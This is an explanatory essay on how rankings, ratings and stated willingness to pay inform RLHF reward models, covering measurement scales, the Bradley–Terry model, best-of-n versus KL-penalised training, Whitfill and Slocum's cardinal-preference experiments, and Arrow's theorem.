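# Rankings or ratings: what each kind of human feedback tells a reward model, and what it loses

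## Rankings, ratings and reward models: the background

A reward model is a program that gives each answer from an AI system a single score estimating how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody can write a formula for a kind reply or a clear explanation, so developers collect human judgements of sample answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

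The people who give the judgements, usually called annotators, can rate answers or compare them. Nathan Lambert illustrates both with sentences about Paris in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. In a rating, the annotator reads one sentence and scores it from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the annotator reads two sentences and picks the better one. An annotator given three or more answers can put them all in order, which makes a ranking. A graded comparison combines rating and comparison: the annotator picks the better answer and adds whether it is slightly or much better.

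Comparisons are the main form of feedback in practice. They are simple and fit easily into standard probability models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some early work on chatbots collected comparisons graded on an eight-point scale but kept only which answer was preferred.

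Whether that discards anything of value depends on what the numbers meant to begin with.

### Ordinal and cardinal data

The usual distinction between order and quantity comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years over whether anyone could measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. Stevens proposed calling any assignment of numerals by rule "measurement", and then asking how far one could change the numbers before they stopped serving their purpose.

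Take the hardness of minerals, which geologists grade from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). Any relabelling that keeps the order does just as well, because the numbers only ever meant "harder than". Stevens called such a scale ordinal, and its permissible transformations are all the increasing functions. Temperature in Celsius is more demanding. One can convert it to Fahrenheit, but one cannot square it without spoiling the comparison between a rise from 10 to 20 degrees and a rise from 20 to 30. The permissible transformations here have the form

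$$x' = ax + b, \quad a > 0,$$

a new unit and a new zero point and nothing else. Stevens called this an interval scale. Economists would call the data cardinal: differences carry meaning, although statements such as "twice as hot" still do not.

The distinction matters even for taking an average. Suppose three people rate two answers from 1 to 7. One answer gets 4, 4 and 4, and the other gets 2, 3 and 6. The first has the higher mean, 4 against 3.67. Suppose the top of the scale is then relabelled so that a 6 counts as 9 and a 7 as 10, which leaves each person's ordering unchanged. The second answer's mean rises to 4.67, so it now has the higher mean. Its median stays at 3, below the first answer's 4, so comparing medians gives the same result before and after. If the ratings are only ordinal, both sets of labels are equally valid, and the result of comparing means depends on an arbitrary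 choice between them.

Stevens wrote that most psychological scales are ordinal, and that researchers who average them anyway often get useful results. The error depends on how unequal the steps on the scale are.

Later theorists made the test stricter. In representational measurement theory, as Luce and Suppes set it out in *Representational Measurement Theory*, researchers start from observations and work out which numerical structure represents them, then how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. An annotator's judgements support an ordinal scale if the annotator can compare any two answers and the judgements are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An interval scale needs further evidence about which differences are equal. Narens (1981) similarly argues that assuming a type of scale means making an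 empirical assumption about the thing measured.

A rating from 1 to 7 is not automatically cardinal just because it is a number. An annotator who gives three answers a 5, a 6 and a 7 has put them in order, but this doesn't show that the step from 5 to 6 was as large in that person's mind as the step from 6 to 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* uses almost exactly this case to show that numerical intervals can be empty of information. The rating form sets the numbers in advance, and annotators may or may not use them in equal steps.

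Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate two answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale and then compare them on a graded scale with no option to declare a tie. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded comparison, so the ratings did contain some information about the strength of preference. But when two answers had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, which means that the five-point scale was too coarse to register many real differences. The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks that the steps on the rating scale are equal in size, because annotators made the two judgements one after the other, and "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are themselves just ordered labels.

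### How developers build a reward model

Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They give it thousands of prompts, have it write two or more answers to each, and ask annotators to judge them. Then they take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it so that its numbers agree with the judgements as closely as possible. How they measure agreement depends on the kind of judgement.

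For comparisons, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it by giving each answer a positive strength $p$ and assuming that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^r$ turns this into

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

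where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training then minimises, over all the comparisons collected,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $y_c$ the answer that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one that the annotator rejected.

Annotators supplied only an order, but the differences between the fitted scores have a definite meaning, which comes from the assumption about probability. If people choose one answer over another 75% of the time, the model scores it about 1.1 points higher, and if they choose it 95% of the time, about 2.9 points higher. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose, which may or may not match how much they care. For example, almost everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to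 the same answer with one, so the fitted gap would be very large even though very little is at stake.

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score changes no predicted comparison, and because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. The model also assumes that preferences are transitive and depend only on score differences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences violate both assumptions.

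For ratings the standard method is regression. The reward model predicts the number that the annotator wrote, and training minimises the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the rating. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give the version for several qualities at once, such as correctness and verbosity, with a separate prediction for each. No pairs are necessary, and the score inherits the zero point and unit of the form. But the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean rating. Regression thus treats the steps of the scale as equal, and if they are not, the trouble with the relabelled 6 carries straight over into the reward model.

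Once the scores exist, developers can use them in more than one way. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters for that. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

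Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the model from moving towards unusual answers that score highly but that the reward model can no longer judge reliably. In the solution Raheja and Pochhi give, the trained model's probability of producing each answer is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores $\beta$ points higher than another, its probability relative to the other therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7. The size of the gaps between scores thus affects the result in this use. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, the best known, train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model,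 but they still use the Bradley–Terry formula.

Reward models have also diversified. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a move from single-score models, which are opaque and easy to exploit, to language models that write a critique before judging, and then to judges that apply a list of explicit criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that single-score models still dominate two of the standard benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Developers can also combine the verdicts on separate criteria into one score, so the question of what a difference between two scores means still applies.

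### Two meanings of "scoring rule"

Readers who move between statistics and voting theory will meet the phrase "scoring rule" in both, with unrelated meanings.

In statistics it is a loss for judging stated probabilities. Suppose that 75% of people prefer one answer to another, and that a model must state a probability $q$ that the next person will. Under the comparison loss above, which Lambert identifies as binary cross-entropy, the expected loss is

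$$-0.75 \ln q - 0.25 \ln(1-q).$$

This comes to 0.56 at $q = 0.75$ and is higher everywhere else, such as 0.65 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $q = 0.5$. The model therefore does best by predicting the true probability. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and many reasonable-looking losses lack it. For example, if the penalty were the distance between $q$ and the outcome (1 if the person prefers the answer, 0 if not), the expected penalty would be $0.75 - 0.5q$, and the model would do best by predicting $q = 1$.

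In voting theory, a positional scoring rule gives points for each place in a ranking and adds them up over the voters. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for the others. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so with three options the places are worth 2, 1 and 0. This meaning is connected to the statistical one in reward modelling. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites work showing that training objectives built on a statistical loss can implicitly carry out a Borda count.

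### Three groups and three answers

Suppose a developer has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and wants to know which is best for a population of three groups. Everyone within a group agrees. Group 1, with 40% of the people, ranks the answers A, B, C. Group 2, with 35%, ranks them B, C, A, and group 3, with 25%, ranks them C, B, A.

Among 100 people, plurality voting gives A 40 points, B 35 and C 25, so A wins. The Borda count gives A 80, B 135 and C 85, so B wins. Which rule picked the better answer depends on how good each answer is for each group. The table gives two possibilities, on a utility scale from 0 to 10.

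| Group | Share | Ranking | Case 1: utility of A, B, C | Case 2: utility of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A, B, C | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 35% | B, C, A | 0, 10, 5 | 8, 10, 9 |
| 3 | 25% | C, B, A | 0, 8, 10 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Average | | | 4.0, **9.1**, 4.25 | **8.8**, 6.15, 5.65 |

In case 1, group 1 likes B almost as much as A, but A is worthless to everyone else, so B is the best answer on average by a wide margin. In case 2, groups 2 and 3 would be content with any of the three answers, but group 1 gets almost nothing from B or C, so A is the best answer on average.

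The rankings are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings must give the same recommendation in both, although no single answer is right for both. Another ten thousand rankings from the same groups would not help, because they would show the same 40, 35 and 25%. Arrow's theorem concerns the limits of voting rules for combining rankings, but a better voting rule would not help either, because the rankings don't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases.

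Ratings could supply it, but only if they are cardinal and also comparable between people. Group 2's utilities in case 2 are its utilities in case 1 multiplied by 0.2, plus 8. An interval scale permits this change of unit and zero point, so the two rows, taken on their own, are the same cardinal data. Yet if group 2's row from case 1 replaces its row in case 2, A's average falls from 8.8 to 6.0 while B's stays at 6.15, so B becomes the best answer. To choose between A and B, the developer has to know that an 8 from group 2 means as much as an 8 from group 1. Economists call this assumption interpersonal comparability, and equal steps on each person's own scale do not establish it.

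## Decide what the reward is for: when strength of preference matters

When only one person's preferences count, there is no need to compare ratings between people, whose 8s might mean different things. But knowing the order of that person's preferences is still different from knowing their strength. Whether this difference causes problems depends on how the developer uses the reward model's scores.

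### Uses that need only the order

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it returns the same answer whether four drafts score 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 1, 2, 3 and 400. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-$n$ sampling, however it spaces its scores.

The exact probabilities show why. Let $p_{\le}(y)$ be the chance that a fresh answer from the language model scores no higher than $y$, and $p_{<}(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, a formula that Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive simplifies to

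$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns } y) = p_{\le}(y)^n - p_{<}(y)^n.$$

This is the chance that none of the $n$ drafts is better than $y$, minus the chance that all of them are worse. The reward affects it only through how it ranks the answers. If the model has two equally likely answers, the system returns the better one 75% of the time with two drafts and 94% of the time with four, no matter how much better that answer is.

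A developer who only wants to pick among drafts can therefore collect plain comparisons and ignore strength.

### Uses that need differences

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model behaves differently, because it multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take two equally likely answers again and set the penalty weight $\beta$ to 1. If the better answer scores 1 point higher, the trained model produces it with probability

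$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 73\%.$$

If it scores 3 points higher, the figure is 95%. Both sets of scores put the answers in the same order.

The unit of the scores doesn't matter, because multiplying every score and $\beta$ by ten changes nothing. But stretching the scores more on some prompts than on others changes the trained model's behavior, because all prompts share the same $\beta$. Suppose the true gap between a safe and a dangerous answer to a medical prompt is 3, and the true gap between an elegant and a clumsy answer to a stylistic prompt is 1. A model trained on the true scores gives the safe answer 95% of the time and the elegant one 73%. If the reward model swaps the two gaps, it still orders every pair correctly, but the trained model gives the dangerous answer 27% of the time and the clumsy one 5%.

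Prompts can also conflict more directly, because a language model has one set of weights and a change that improves its answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two candidate models and three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, which raises the reward by 100. Model B is better on the other two, but only in things like spelling and style, which raise the reward by 0.2 each. Model A has a much higher average true reward, but counting wins favours B by two to one.

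Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), by contrast, argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to get the order right, since its job is to identify the good answer. They propose training it as an ordinary classifier. This is correct for best-of-$n$. It would also be correct for reinforcement learning if training could reach the top answer to every prompt at once, with no penalty and no interference between prompts. The size of each improvement would then be irrelevant because there would be no trade-offs. Actual training falls short of that ideal, if only because of the penalty, and the disagreement is about how far.

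Sessa and colleagues train on order alone by teaching a language model to imitate best-of-$n$, which amounts, up to a small correction, to using $\log p_{\le}(y)$ as the reward. But this replaces the unknown strengths of preference with a fixed convention. Moving from the median answer to the best one raises the reward by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on every prompt, whether it is about a drug dose or a birthday poem.

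The spacing of scores also affects how fast a language model improves in training. Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward and made a copy that kept its ranking but separated the answers less. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on the copy, and others on imperfect reward models, with all scores normalised to the same scale. The copy ordered every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that ordered only 59 to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly.

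This is weaker support for cardinal data than it may seem. Some of the imperfect reward models also beat the true reward in the early rounds, so wide gaps in reward helped whether or not they matched those in the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner, and they can even reverse.

### Strength from lotteries

If a use of the reward depends on the size of differences in utility, we have to define what those differences mean. The classic definition comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1947 derived cardinal utility from choices between lotteries.

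Take three answers to a medical question: an accurate one, a vague but safe one, and a dangerously wrong one. Give the accurate answer utility 1 and the dangerous one utility 0, which merely fixes the unit and the zero point. Then offer the person a choice between the vague answer for certain and a lottery that yields the accurate answer with probability $p$ and the dangerous one otherwise. Raise or lower $p$ until the person is indifferent. The lottery's expected utility is

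$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

so the vague answer has utility $p$. Someone who is indifferent at $p = 0.95$ finds the vague answer nearly as good as the accurate one. Someone who is indifferent at $p = 0.6$ finds it much worse. Both people rank the three answers identically.

The method works if the person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. The preferences are continuous, so some indifference point $p$ exists. They are also independent, which means that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. Under these conditions, a utility function exists whose expected value ranks all lotteries, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability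 in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to reward learning, where choices between lotteries likewise determine the total reward of a course of action up to zero point and unit.

Economists have long disputed whether such numbers measure strength of preference in the everyday sense. Savage warned against confusing them with the older idea of utility without risk (Quiggin, 2002, *Expected utility*), and Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The person who is indifferent at 0.95 may think highly of vague answers or may just hate gambling with their health, and we can't tell which from the number.

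This matters less for a reward model than for a theory of welfare, because a language model samples its answers. A developer choosing between two models is therefore choosing between two lotteries, and people's choices between lotteries measure exactly the utilities needed for that decision. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. In the medical case, a model that gives the accurate answer 90% of the time and the dangerous one 10% of the time has an expected utility of 0.9. The first person above would prefer a model that is always vague, while the second would much prefer this one.

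The practical drawback of deriving ratings from lottery choices is that developers would have to show annotators odds thousands of times. Whitfill and Slocum list the method only as an idea for future work.

### Strength from choice frequency

The Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from how often people choose one answer over another, without using lotteries. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that justifies this. Each answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives it with some personal error and picks whichever answer seems better. The difference between the errors on two answers follows the same standard logistic distribution for every pair. The share of annotators who choose the better answer then depends only on the gap between the two true utilities, measured in units of typical error.

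The information about strength therefore comes entirely from annotators' mistakes. If they never erred, they would choose the better answer every time, and their choices would reveal only the order of the answers. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for sequences of actions. They show that noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind reveal more about the reward than perfect ones do, but only because of the precise form of the noise. Many other kinds of noise would not have this effect.

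The inferred reward gaps also depend on the shape of the error distribution. Under Bradley–Terry, a pair that splits 99 to 1 has a gap 4.2 times as large as a pair that splits 75 to 25. Under Thurstone's older model, which assumes normally distributed errors, the ratio is 3.4. If comparisons record only the winner, the developer can't tell directly which distribution is right.

A more basic problem, raised by the earlier spelling example, is that people can agree equally often about differences that matter unequally. Whitfill and Slocum test Bradley–Terry by comparing a pair of answers that differ by a spelling mistake with a pair in which one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone rejects the worse answer in both pairs. If 99% do so each time, Bradley–Terry assigns both pairs a reward gap of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, and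 training treats the spelling mistake as seriously as the medical error. Thurstone, the psychologist who founded this style of measurement, recognized the general difficulty in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), where he wrote that differences people notice equally often "are not always equal, not even psychologically".

The opposite failure occurs when an important difference is hard to see. A fluent medical answer may contain an error that most annotators miss, so that only 55% of them prefer the correct version. Bradley–Terry then reports a gap of 0.2. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model the log-odds of choosing correctly are

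$$\eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference a careful judge would see, $\beta$ is how much attention the annotator gives to it (a different quantity from the penalty weight above), and $\eta$ covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. A large $\Delta$ with little attention produces the same choices as a small $\Delta$ with a lot, so collecting more of the same comparisons can't tell them apart.

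Uneven attention can even put answers in the wrong order. Suppose annotators compare each pair of three answers 100 times. A beats both B and C by 53 to 47, but B's advantage over C is easier to spot, so B beats C by 62 to 38. The majorities all support the ranking A, B, C. But when all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit orders answers by total wins, so it ranks B first, with 109 wins to A's 106. Xing constructs a case of this kind, and also finds that human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, contain cyclic patterns that sampling noise doesn't explain and that no single set of scores can represent.

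Ordinary preference data contains little direct evidence of how often people would choose one answer over another. Sun and colleagues point out that in reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, 130 models took part in over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A reward model has to estimate how often people would choose an answer from their choices in similar cases, so the fitted gaps between rewards depend on which cases the network treats as similar.

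The gaps between scores also depend on how the developer assembled the pairs. Developers commonly sample $N$ answers and pair the best, as the chosen answer, with a weaker one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what Bradley–Terry learns when the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same language model. The scores put the answers in the right order, but when each individual answer is rare, the score is approximately $(N-1)\ln F$ plus a constant, where $F$ is the answer's percentile among the model's answers. For the same preferences, the gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is then about 1.8 if the developer sampled 4 answers at a time and 8.8 if the developer sampled 16.

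Other signals could supply some of the missing information about preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues use the time an annotator takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some annotators are quick on every comparison, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. It then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the rewards of two responses when the annotator chose between them faster. Under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength can determine utility up to the choice of zero point and unit. In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61 to 83% as much data.

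The same paper introduces a measure of whether a reward model has learned strength of preference. It is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between answers, ignoring which answer is ahead. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation, where the true gaps are known, but they can generally only approximate it with real annotators.

### Why comparisons within prompts cannot settle the choice

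Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of the medical error example. Suppose a dataset records which of two answers to the same prompt the developer prefers. However many of these comparisons it contains, no algorithm that uses only this dataset is guaranteed to pick the developer's most preferred model for every possible preference and every possible set of models.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to prompt 1, and model 2 gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce the same dataset. But the first developer cares more about prompt 1 and prefers model 1 overall, while the second cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model 2. An algorithm given only the dataset must return the same model to both, so one developer gets the model they like less.

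This is the earlier problem of the three groups with prompts in place of people. A second theorem in the paper identifies what is missing. Two reward functions rank all models identically exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \quad a > 0.$$

The zero point $b(x)$ may differ from prompt to prompt, but the unit $a$ must be the same for all of them, whether the prompt asks for medical advice or a poem. The developer therefore needs to know only how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, not how good either is in absolute terms.

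The theorem covers comparisons without noise. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly and annotators judged each pair many times, choice frequencies would supply the common unit and the proof would not apply. That is why the test with the spelling mistake matters so much to the argument. The theorem also proves only that an algorithm must sometimes choose wrongly. Worst-case bounds on distortion address how much worse the wrong choice can be.

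To show that such trade-offs arise in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples while training a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began. Some of these increases could reflect ordinary failure to generalise rather than trade-offs between prompts, so the figure is suggestive at best.

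### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators for a price. The annotator puts the better of two answers on top, then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The reward model $r$ learns to reproduce the stated amount $w$ by minimising

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

over all the judgements, where $y'$ is the better answer. Money has an advantage over a scale from 1 to 5, since \$5 is five times \$1, while a rating of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. If the stated amounts are accurate and cover all the answers, maximising the resulting reward always selects the preferred model.

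Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave over 25,000 such judgements on answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount took only about 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. For part of the data, they expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement instead of in dollars. In one high-value example, the prompt asked for common data structures, and the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error message. In one low-value example, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and one was a little more formal.

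Whitfill and Slocum report two further checks on the data. In the first, the stated amounts are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. It is not, at least under the assumptions that Sun and colleagues set out, because the logistic distribution then describes the errors in judging one pair, while the true gaps across thousands of different pairs could have any distribution. In the second, more useful check, a model trained on the amounts predicted them on held-out pairs with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on comparisons alone. The amounts therefore contained some consistent information that the comparisons had not supplied.

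### Whether the extra information helped

The most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge each model as a whole. Annotators compared the answers to each prompt and stated what the difference was worth. Separately, they said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum then used DPO, and a cardinal version of it trained on the stated amounts, to set how much weight to give each model.

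The cardinal version favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, against 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials, of which the cardinal version got 44 right and DPO 16. Twelve of those trials count as right for both because the annotator was indifferent. It makes sense that the methods rarely disagreed, because with three prompts the model that wins two is usually the better one. Strength of preference changes the verdict only when one prompt outweighs the other two.

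This is good evidence that the stated amounts mean something, since they predicted a judgement the annotators made separately. But Whitfill and Slocum disclose that they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

A second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true rewards. One language model with 7 billion parameters learned from the exact gaps between scores, and another learned only from which score was higher. The first reached a mean true reward 50% higher than the second, and its reward after 2,000 training steps was already higher than the second's after 14,000. It did no better on pairs with small gaps, but clearly better on pairs with large ones. No human reports strength of preference as exactly as the simulation did, so the result shows how much this information could help under ideal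 conditions.

In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same kind of language model on the real judgements. They tested how often each trained model favoured the answer the annotator preferred, then ran both models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
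| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match the theory's prediction. The cardinal version gets about as many pairs right overall as DPO, but more of the important ones. In exchange, it does 11 percentage points worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum describe DPO's advantage on style as wasted effort, which is fair if the annotators' amounts accurately reflect how little style matters.

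The differences are less convincing than the pattern. Both models agree with the annotators only slightly more often than chance. The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight. At a tenth of the main setting, the cardinal version leads by 65% to 50% on the unweighted measure, and at two and a half times the main setting, both fall to 34%. On Arena-Hard, the improvement is over half in relative terms, but the loss rate falls only from 96% to 94%. The two models are practically equal on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU.

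There are also doubts about the amounts, partly because nobody paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis which found that hypothetical and real payments do not differ greatly, but that evidence comes from other kinds of goods, and few people have experience paying for small improvements to a paragraph. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that each extra dollar is worth the same, which is reasonable for one person and small sums.

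Comparing dollar amounts across people is not reasonable. A rich annotator might pay \$100 to avoid a medical error and a poor one \$10, even though both care about it equally. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. That removes the effect of income if income is the only difference between annotators, but it also removes any real difference between someone who cares a great deal about the quality of answers and someone who hardly cares.

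This doesn't matter for their theorem, because it concerns a single preference, which they interpret as the developer's. But the data came from five people, who agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

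## Decide how to combine groups: what Arrow's theorem rules out

When annotators disagree, as those five often did, the developer's response should depend on why. Sometimes annotators are making imperfect guesses at the same fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, and pooling their judgements averages out the mistakes. But they may also want different things from an answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that learning a reward from people with different preferences is a problem for social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A reward model's scores put answers in order, so any procedure that turns several groups' rankings into a reward model also combines those rankings into one.

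The obvious rule is to put one answer above another whenever most people prefer it, but this doesn't always produce a ranking. It does for the three groups in the earlier example. B beats A by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%, so the collective ranking is B, C, A. But suppose group 3 ranks the answers C, A, B instead of C, B, A. Now A beats B by 65% to 35%, while B still beats C and C still beats A. These majorities form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785.

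### Arrow's five conditions

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
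3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, and with only two options it meets that one too, because there can be no cycle.

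*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) proves that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator.

The proof starts with the case where everyone ranks B either first or last. The collective ranking must then also put B first or last, even if people are evenly split. If it put B in between, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, we could move C above A in everyone's ranking. Because B is at one end of each ranking, this changes nobody's preference between A and B or between B and C. By independence, the collective ranking still has A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so A is at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so C must be strictly higher, which is a contradiction.

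If everyone ranks B last, B is also last collectively. If people then move B to the top of their rankings one at a time, B ends up first for everyone and therefore first collectively. B can never be in between in the collective ranking, so at some point one person's change moves it from last to first.

This pivotal person decides between A and C. Suppose they rank A first, B second and C third. Everyone whose ranking changed earlier keeps B first, everyone else keeps B last, and all these others order A and C however they like. People's preferences between A and B are the same as just before the jump, when B was last in the collective ranking, so A comes above B. Their preferences between B and C are the same as just after the jump, when B was first, so B comes above C. The collective ranking therefore puts A above C, however the others rank those two, and by independence this remains true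 wherever people put B.

Repeating the argument with C in place of B shows that someone decides between A and B. It has to be the same pivotal person, because the collective order of A and B changed when only that person's ranking changed.

### What the Borda count gives up

Almost all familiar ways of voting on three or more options with rankings violate independence. The Borda count is a good example, because we can watch it happen with three people and four answers:

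| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1's ranking | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
| Person 2's ranking | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Person 3's ranking | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Points for A | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Points for B | 2 + 3 + 3 = **8** | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 |

Person 1 still prefers A to B, and the other two still prefer B to A. But A now wins, because person 1 has moved B below C and D.

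This can happen to a reward model too. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit orders answers by total wins, which is the Borda order. If the developer had sampled only A and B, B would have beaten A two to one both before and after the change. With C and D in the data, A wins after the change. So which of two answers scores higher can depend on which other answers the developer sampled.

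Scholars disagree about whether this is a fault. Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. The choice among the survivors, he argued, shouldn't depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. Gerry Mackie replied that the condition also excludes options that are plainly relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide between Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) goes further and calls it an unfortunate idea to impose independence on any ethical method of combining preferences.

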